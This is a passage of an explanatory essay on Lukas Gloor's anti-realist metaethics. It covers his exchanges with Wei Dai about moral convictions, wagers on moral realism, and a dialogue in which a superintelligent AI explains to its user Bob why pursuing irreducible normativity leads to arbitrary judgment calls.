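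He is just as critical of some people who make up their minds early. He thinks it is a mistake to do so because you believe that anti-realism makes it impossible to be wrong about your values, or that a rational agent must have a precise ranking of all outcomes, so that leaving anything open would be a failing. A better reason is that you can't help being convinced and also understand the alternatives well enough, for example, to pass as a supporter of a rival view when arguing for it. Another is that your views seem too important to expose to a process that might make you lose them for reasons you would not endorse.

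Gloor says he drew up these lists assuming that his own form of anti-realism is correct. This matters most for his advice about disagreement. If there is one right answer, disagreement from thoughtful people is evidence that you have made a mistake. Someone who is unsure about realism should therefore give it some weight rather than dismiss it as a bad reason.

### Wei Dai's case for waiting

Gloor's most persistent critic on this point is Wei Dai, who has long argued that we should be far less certain about philosophy. In a comment under the 2022 post, Dai wrote that he was confused about consciousness and about whether some things are in some sense more real than others. He asked how it could be right or safe to form moral convictions while so confused, when technology might later make him intelligent enough to find new arguments. He also didn't see how he could form a conviction even if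 he wanted to, because a persuasive argument might change his mind tomorrow. The only protection he could think of was to hard-code a belief or refuse to listen to arguments, which seemed dangerous to him.

Gloor replied that convictions are much weaker than that. They are views that a person is very confident of keeping, though people are occasionally wrong about this. Convictions are distinctive because the person minds how they might change. If Gloor joined a group that admired beetroot and peer pressure taught him to like it, he would not consider this much of a tragedy, but he would if peer pressure changed his moral convictions.

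Gloor agreed that he and Dai should defer on consciousness, which does not seem urgent. But he thought some people could reasonably decide other questions now, including whether to live for themselves or for others. That choice affects what they do today, and its difficulty has little to do with future technology. He thought the broad outlines of population ethics could also be decided now, because it was "fairly easy to see" that no new consideration would bring all sophisticated reasoners to the same view. This is a bold prediction, since it covers arguments nobody has thought of yet, which are what Dai wants to wait for.

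In October and November 2025, they resumed the argument on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, under *Reminder*, a post that called morality an unsolved problem. Dai worried about people who want AI systems to share or serve human values but assume that they already know what values are. For example, they may think that people can't be wrong about their own values, so giving people more power is enough. Dai feared that many people have values that shift easily and no interest in careful reflection, and that giving them godlike powers might turn out as badly as a takeover by hostile AI.

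Gloor shared much of this worry. He thought that letting people reflect with the help of their own "aligned" AIs would probably go poorly for them and for humanity. Anti-realism did not lessen his concern, because a process without a single correct result can still go wrong in many ways. He added that the public would also have to be convinced that any plan for dividing influence over the future was fair. Dai accepted that an anti-realist could see the danger, but feared that a mistaken theory of values would lead people to make it worse.

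Their main disagreement was about whether to commit to a way of reasoning. Gloor argued that nobody can stay neutral while waiting, because thinking about metaethics already requires assumptions about how concepts work, such as whether irreducible normativity makes sense. Without some fixed assumptions, he argued, the thinking never ends. Dai asked why anyone should fix them now, when future tools might show us what we would conclude after a hundred years of reasoning from each set, and we could choose with that knowledge. Dai also asked whether Gloor would have told people a thousand years ago to commit themselves, and if not, why he did not wait another thousand years himself.

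Gloor replied that waiting has drawbacks. He doubted that he would have worked as hard, or found as many important considerations, if he had not been sure that he wanted to reduce suffering. He also suggested that a far more intelligent Dai might see many more considerations and feel just as lost, and would then have waited for nothing.

Dai's argument about assumptions is stronger. Everyone has to reason from some assumptions, but people can use one without being certain of it, as scientists do with a working hypothesis. Gloor grants that someone could in theory write whole books exploring ideas they were unsure of, but says that he could not have found the energy for it and that this might be true of people in general. That is a fair reason to allow people convictions about what to live for, but it doesn't make those convictions more likely to hold up under better thinking.

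Gloor asked whether Dai had imagined what it is like to have strong moral intuitions, since being told to return to uncertainty felt wrong to Gloor. Dai asked him in return to imagine persuading someone whose intuitions about metaethics were as strong as his but different. Dai wanted to know whether that person should become less certain, or whether everyone should be sure of their own answer even though only one answer is true. Gloor did not reply. In population ethics, he could say that two people may be sure of different answers without either being mistaken. It is harder for him to say this about metaethics, because he thinks that believers in irreducible normativity are confused.

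## Metaethical fanaticism and wagers on moral realism

Someone can think moral realism is probably false and still act as though it were true. Gloor calls this wagering on moral realism. A donor might reason that if there is no moral truth, it makes no difference which charity gets the money, so only the possibility of a moral truth should affect the choice. Gloor distinguishes two such wagers. He rejects the wager on irreducible normativity for nearly everyone but thinks a wager on naturalist realism works for some people.

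### How a small chance could decide everything

The essayist Tomasik, in *Why the Modesty Argument for Moral Realism Fails*, sets out the wager as a calculation of expected value, in which each possibility counts in proportion to its probability. If p is the probability that realism is true, the expected value of an act is

p × (its value if realism is true) + (1 − p) × (its value if realism is false).

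Someone who thinks that nothing matters without realism puts zero in the second bracket. Only the first half of the sum then affects which act ranks higher, however small p is. The same happens if actions matter somewhat without realism but infinitely more with it.

In *Why the Irreducible Normativity Wager (Mostly) Fails*, Gloor (2020) builds the wager from an argument for moral realism in Huemer's (2013) *An Ontological Proof of Moral Realism*. Huemer's argument relies on the Probabilistic Reasons Principle. Suppose that knowing some fact would give you a reason to act, and that knowing it was false would give you no reason against acting. According to the principle, any evidence for the fact then gives you some reason to act. For example, a man who likes firing his gun at random in the woods has a reason to stop if there is any chance of hitting someone, though the reason gets weaker as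 the chance gets smaller.

Huemer applies this principle to torturing babies. If we knew that it was objectively wrong, we would have a reason not to do it, and if we knew that it wasn't, we would still have no reason to do it. Nobody has conclusively refuted realism, so there is some reason to think that torturing babies is objectively wrong, and therefore a reason to avoid it. Huemer argues that this last reason doesn't depend on anyone's desires or attitudes, which makes it an objective moral reason, so realism is true. Francén (2024) objects in *A Failed Proof of Moral Realism* that anti-realists can accept the principle as correct by their own standards. Huemer needs it to be true regardless of anyone's attitudes, which assumes what he set out to prove, that claims about reasons can be true in that way.

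Even a successful proof would not be enough to support the wager. Huemer admits that a low probability that an act is objectively wrong gives us only a weak reason not to do it. In Gloor's example, someone believes in irreducible reasons of self-interest, which favour buying a watch, and thinks there is a 1% chance that moral reasons also exist, which would favour giving the money to charity. Huemer's argument gives this person a certain but weak reason to donate, and their reasons to buy the watch may well outweigh it.

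The 1% matters much more if the person is 99% sure that there are no irreducible reasons of any kind, including self-interested ones, because then no other irreducible reason weighs against the reason to donate. Several effective altruists told Gloor that irreducibly normative reasons are always decisive, since what we do matters infinitely less without them. On that view, we must either be completely certain that there is no irreducible normativity or act as though there were.

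### Objections to the wager

One objection to the wager is that a confused idea can't tell us what to do. Tomasik compares the wager to praying to an all-good square circle because the prayer would do enormous good if the square circle existed. He also gives the reply that many intelligent people think moral realism makes sense, so anyone who finds it meaningless may have missed something. Gloor partly accepts this, but he warns against counting people who give irreducible normativity some credence only out of respect for others' opinions, and he thinks few people confidently claim to understand it. These points may justify a very low probability, but the wager works with any probability above zero.

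MacAskill (2013) raises a second objection in *The Infectiousness of Nihilism*. He distinguishes the claim that all acts have zero value from the claim that they have no objective value at all. If they have no objective value, the second bracket of Tomasik's formula is undefined, which makes the whole sum undefined. Even a slight suspicion that there are no objective values then "infects" the calculation for every act.

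Someone 99.9% sure of realism would be just as unable to calculate expected value, so the difficulty affects the general project of using it under moral uncertainty. Gloor later said in the comments that he perhaps shouldn't have called infectiousness a counter-argument. He thinks of it as evidence that the realist and anti-realist ways of deciding what matters are too different for a straightforward wager.

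A defender of the wager could also avoid calculating expected values. Tarsney (2018) explains in *Rejecting Supererogationism* that the philosopher Jacob Ross imagined having to send a runaway trolley left or right while being 99% sure that nothing matters. The remaining 1% of his credence favours going left. Ross concluded that he should go left, because nihilism gives no opposing reason to go right.

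MacAskill showed that this style of reasoning can go in circles when theories don't compare some options. Suppose one theory ranks A above B, another ranks B above C, and a third ranks C above A, and each leaves the remaining option unranked. If we followed every unopposed reason, we would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. To avoid this, MacAskill required that all the other theories rate the two options as equal, but nihilism doesn't rate anything.

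Tarsney repairs the argument with a negative definition of equality. Two options are equal if neither is better than the other and both compare in the same way with everything else. If nothing is better than anything, all options are equal, so Ross can ignore nihilism again. Tarsney sees a further problem in forms of nihilism which imply that no claim about what anyone should do is true, including the rule Ross relies on. A person who is nearly sure of such a view would have to follow a rule they think is probably false. Tarsney suggests that some rules of rationality may bind us whether or not we believe them, but leaves the question open.

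MichaelStJules, commenting on Gloor's post, brought up Tarsney's rule and then pointed out that it is of little use, because it applies only if we give no credence to any theory that favours the other option. To use it, the donor with the watch would have to be certain that egoism is false, and even that involuntary suffering isn't good. It is hard to see how anyone could justify such certainty while keeping an open mind about irreducible normativity.

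Gloor's decisive objection is that the wager assumes the infinite difference in importance it needs. Realism and anti-realism are both views about how to decide which goals to pursue, and there is no neutral position from which to compare the importance of their goals. For anti-realists, failing to do what they care about "can be as catastrophic as it gets." Their reasons may count for nothing from the realist's standpoint, but anyone who adopts that standpoint has already sided with realism.

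Tomasik makes a similar point by using respect for other people's opinions against the wager. Most anti-realists think that things still matter without moral realism, so a modest person can't be certain that the stakes are zero if realism is false. Suppose realism has a 1% chance of being true, and there is a 10% chance that things matter just as much if it is false. Anti-realism then contributes about ten times as much to the expected stakes as realism does. This answers the version of the wager in which nothing matters if realism is false, but not the version in which the stakes are infinite if realism is true, because even a small chance of infinite stakes outweighs everything finite. Gloor's objection covers both versions, since he denies that there is any neutral measure on which the stakes under realism could be infinite.

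He also doubts that many people would say the infinite difference reflects what they care about. People who want to "do the most good" usually have something in mind, such as helping others. If they found out that the phrase meant collecting pebbles, they would stop describing their aim that way.

### Metaethical fanaticism

Gloor grants that the wager works in one case. Some people may want so badly to follow irreducible normativity that they make it their only life goal, and keep it even if they come to think anti-realism is almost certainly true. By their own values, they should then act as though irreducible normativity existed, which is also how they should act if it did. Gloor calls this stance metaethical fanaticism. He had met two people in effective altruism who claimed to hold it and seemed willing to bet their life's impact on it.

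In expected-value theory, "fanaticism" usually means letting a tiny probability of an enormous payoff outweigh a near-certain benefit of ordinary size. Metaethical fanatics don't need an enormous payoff, because they think nothing matters if moral realism is false. Similarly, someone whose only wish is to find a lost brother may keep searching at odds of a thousand to one without thinking the reunion would be infinitely valuable.

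Fanaticism can also mean ruthlessness towards people with other values. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor argues that moral realism may encourage this. If one true theory settles everything in morality, people with other aims are mistaken, and it becomes tempting to "play dirty" against them. Gloor gives no evidence that realists behave worse, and Tomasik mentions a suggestion that belief in realism may make people behave better. Realists can also hold that the true morality requires respect for people who are wrong about it, or worry that they are wrong themselves.

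### Bob and his AI

Gloor tries to dissuade people from metaethical fanaticism with a dialogue that follows it to an absurd result. Bob has built a safe and helpful superintelligent AI and asks it to do the most good. The AI offers to implement what Bob would value if he had plenty of time to think and could talk to the best philosophers in history. Bob declines, because his own views might be biased and he wants what is good in an irreducibly normative sense.

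The AI tells Bob that this description doesn't single out anything definite. When he asks how sure it is, it says it has roughly a 0.2% chance of being wrong in a way that would matter to a fully informed Bob. It may have misunderstood what people like Parfit mean, or made a mistake in reasoning about the parts of the concept. Bob, who had expected an even lower number, is delighted and asks for whatever has the highest chance of being morally good.

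But the 0.2% is the sum of many hypotheses about what irreducible normativity might be. To compromise between them, the AI would have to decide how much weight to give each, and it offers Bob some options. Bob protests that he doesn't want to pick anything and just wants the proper way to deal with uncertainty, but the AI doesn't know of one. If it chose by itself, the result could depend on when Bob asked and on accidents of its design. Even choosing at random would require deciding what to randomise over.

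The AI suggests going back to ordinary moral questions, where Bob could at least rely on intuitions about familiar things. He refuses, saying he doesn't think he cares what happens in the other 99.8% of cases. This sets off a safety check that Bob had ordered, mainly to restrain people who are too willing to follow their own moral views. The AI must now make sure Bob understands his request.

The AI warns Bob that the more he insists on objectivity, the less room there is for anything people normally associate with morality, such as making people happy. It might end up using most of the universe's resources to maximise entropy, a physical measure of disorder, or some strange kind of complexity. Bob says he is pretty confident that goodness has nothing to do with entropy. The AI replies that this would make a substantial difference only if he treated it as an axiom. Bob then tries requiring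 that goodness be connected in some way with the well-being of sentient creatures, but realises that he would then no longer care only about what is objectively good. The AI adds that this differs only in degree from the other judgment calls he has been avoiding, and asks whether he could come to like the idea of making them.

It isn't obvious why Bob's confidence about entropy should count for so little. Suppose that, if irreducible normativity makes sense at all, it is a hundred times more likely to favour well-being than entropy. Even though both possibilities are very improbable, an AI that followed the odds would mostly promote well-being if the stakes were similar. To avoid this conclusion, the AI needs the stronger claim that if an apparently meaningless concept turned out to have a meaning, human intuitions would be almost no guide to it, and a realist can reject that claim.

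A commenter called MaxRa described a version of Bob who is still a realist but would tell the AI to start with joy, which seems unquestionably good, and suffering, which seems undeniably bad, while staying open to other conclusions. This Bob treats joy as evidence about what is good rather than as an axiom, so he doesn't have to choose between entropy and giving up objectivity. Some realists think that the value of joy is part of how it feels. In January 2021 Gloor listed a wager on that view as a separate argument that he also finds unconvincing, but the dialogue doesn't discuss the view.

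Gloor told another commenter, MichaelA, that he had made the AI very confident to bring out the implications and that its arguments aren't obviously true. So the dialogue shows what people whose only goal is to follow irreducible normativity would have to accept if it were probably meaningless, but it can't show that it is meaningless. Some of them might accept the outcome, since it would horrify Bob only if he had given up his commitment to irreducible normativity, and MichaelA doubted that he was certain to be horrified even then.

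### Wagers with finite stakes

MichaelA thought realism was very probably false but largely acted as though it were true, mostly as a precaution. Such a person might hold that things matter "a million times more" under realism, but not infinitely more. Or they might hold that things matter infinitely more but ignore any probability below 0.01%. MichaelA thought neither policy would commit them to behaving like Bob if they heard what Bob hears. Gloor agreed that his objections don't cover weaker wagers and had already said so in an endnote to the earlier post.

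With Bob's numbers, he would still carry on under both policies. If realism has a 0.2% chance, the odds against it are 499 to 1, so a finite wager succeeds if realism raises the stakes more than 499-fold. A million-fold increase gives the realist side about 2,000 times the weight of the other. The AI warns that it couldn't achieve much for any single version of realism, but even if it achieved only a hundredth of what was possible, the threshold would rise to just under 50,000. The 0.01% cut-off doesn't exclude realism either, because 0.2% is twenty times as high.

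MichaelA is right that under both policies Bob could eventually stop if the evidence against realism kept growing. Under the cut-off, he might be able to stop immediately if he applied it to each hypothesis separately, because dividing the 0.2% equally among more than twenty hypotheses leaves each below 0.01%. Whether he should carry on would then depend on how finely he divides the possibilities, which is another judgment call.

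Gloor's objection to the infinite wager also applies to the million-fold figure. If no neutral scale measures realist stakes against anti-realist ones, only a person's own values can fix the ratio, whether at a million, at 499 or at one. He doesn't argue against people who feel that actions matter somewhat more under irreducible normativity, but he thinks the force of their wager depends on how attached they are to the idea.

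MichaelA concluded that, in practice, humanity should keep its options open and reflect for some decades or centuries, then act on anti-realism if it had found no moral truth. Gloor replied that anti-realists also have strong reasons to favour reflection, though these feel less like a forced move. MichaelA agreed, but added that under anti-realism the case for reflection depends on what a person happens to value.

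### The wager on naturalist realism

Naturalist realism predicts that careful reasoners would converge, so wagering on it means deferring strongly to reflection. Many anti-realists would do this anyway, so Gloor asks whose actions the wager would change.

In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor compares the possible moral views to a landscape. Someone unsure about metaethics looks into fog and can't tell what is behind it. If the fog lifts to reveal a single unmistakable mountain, realism is true. If it reveals several separate mountains, each is a complete and defensible moral view, and it makes no sense to ask which one is correct. People can also mistake the foot of one huge, distant mountain for a group of hills.

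Suppose a donor who wants to do good sees several mountains, and choosing any of them would feel arbitrary. This donor loses nothing by continuing to look and might discover that there is only one mountain, so Gloor thinks the wager works here. Another donor sees the same mountains but has already chosen one, for example by making it a life goal to help people who exist or will exist anyway. Returning to open-minded reflection would mean giving up that conviction. Gloor thinks that giving it up would be a real loss if there are several mountains, just as bad as missing the moral truth would be if one exists.

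His reason is that moral motivation is the same kind of thing in both cases, which he calls a common currency. The second donor might have first become interested in ethics through Peter Singer's argument that ignoring distant poverty is like letting a child drown in front of you. The donor would have been moved by what happens to the child, without first checking whether helping met a definition of "moral". If everyone who thought carefully about it would come to share the donor's view, it is the moral truth, and otherwise it is one defensible view among several. The donor's reasons for living by it are the same either way. So realism can't override the donor's conviction, and if realism is improbable, the donor has only a correspondingly weak reason to defer more to reflection.

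A believer in irreducible normativity has no reason to accept this claim, because on that view neither the features that move the donor nor other people's agreement makes an aim right. The claim fits naturalist realism much better, since on that view moral truth consists of ordinary features such as the effects of poverty on a child.

But even a naturalist may want to be right about altruism as well as to help particular people. Huemer imagines God telling you that you have most reason to press a button, but not why. He thinks it would be rational to press it, out of a general wish to do what you have most reason to do. A donor might likewise switch charities on learning that all ideal reasoners favoured the other one, before hearing their arguments. Gloor can explain this as a response to evidence of a mistake, but such a donor might also feel that more is at stake when there is something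 to be right about. Gloor's argument shows that people can care just as much without a single correct answer, as he points out many anti-realists in effective altruism do, but not that everyone must. The more a donor cares about the realist case relative to the anti-realist one, the stronger the wager is for them.
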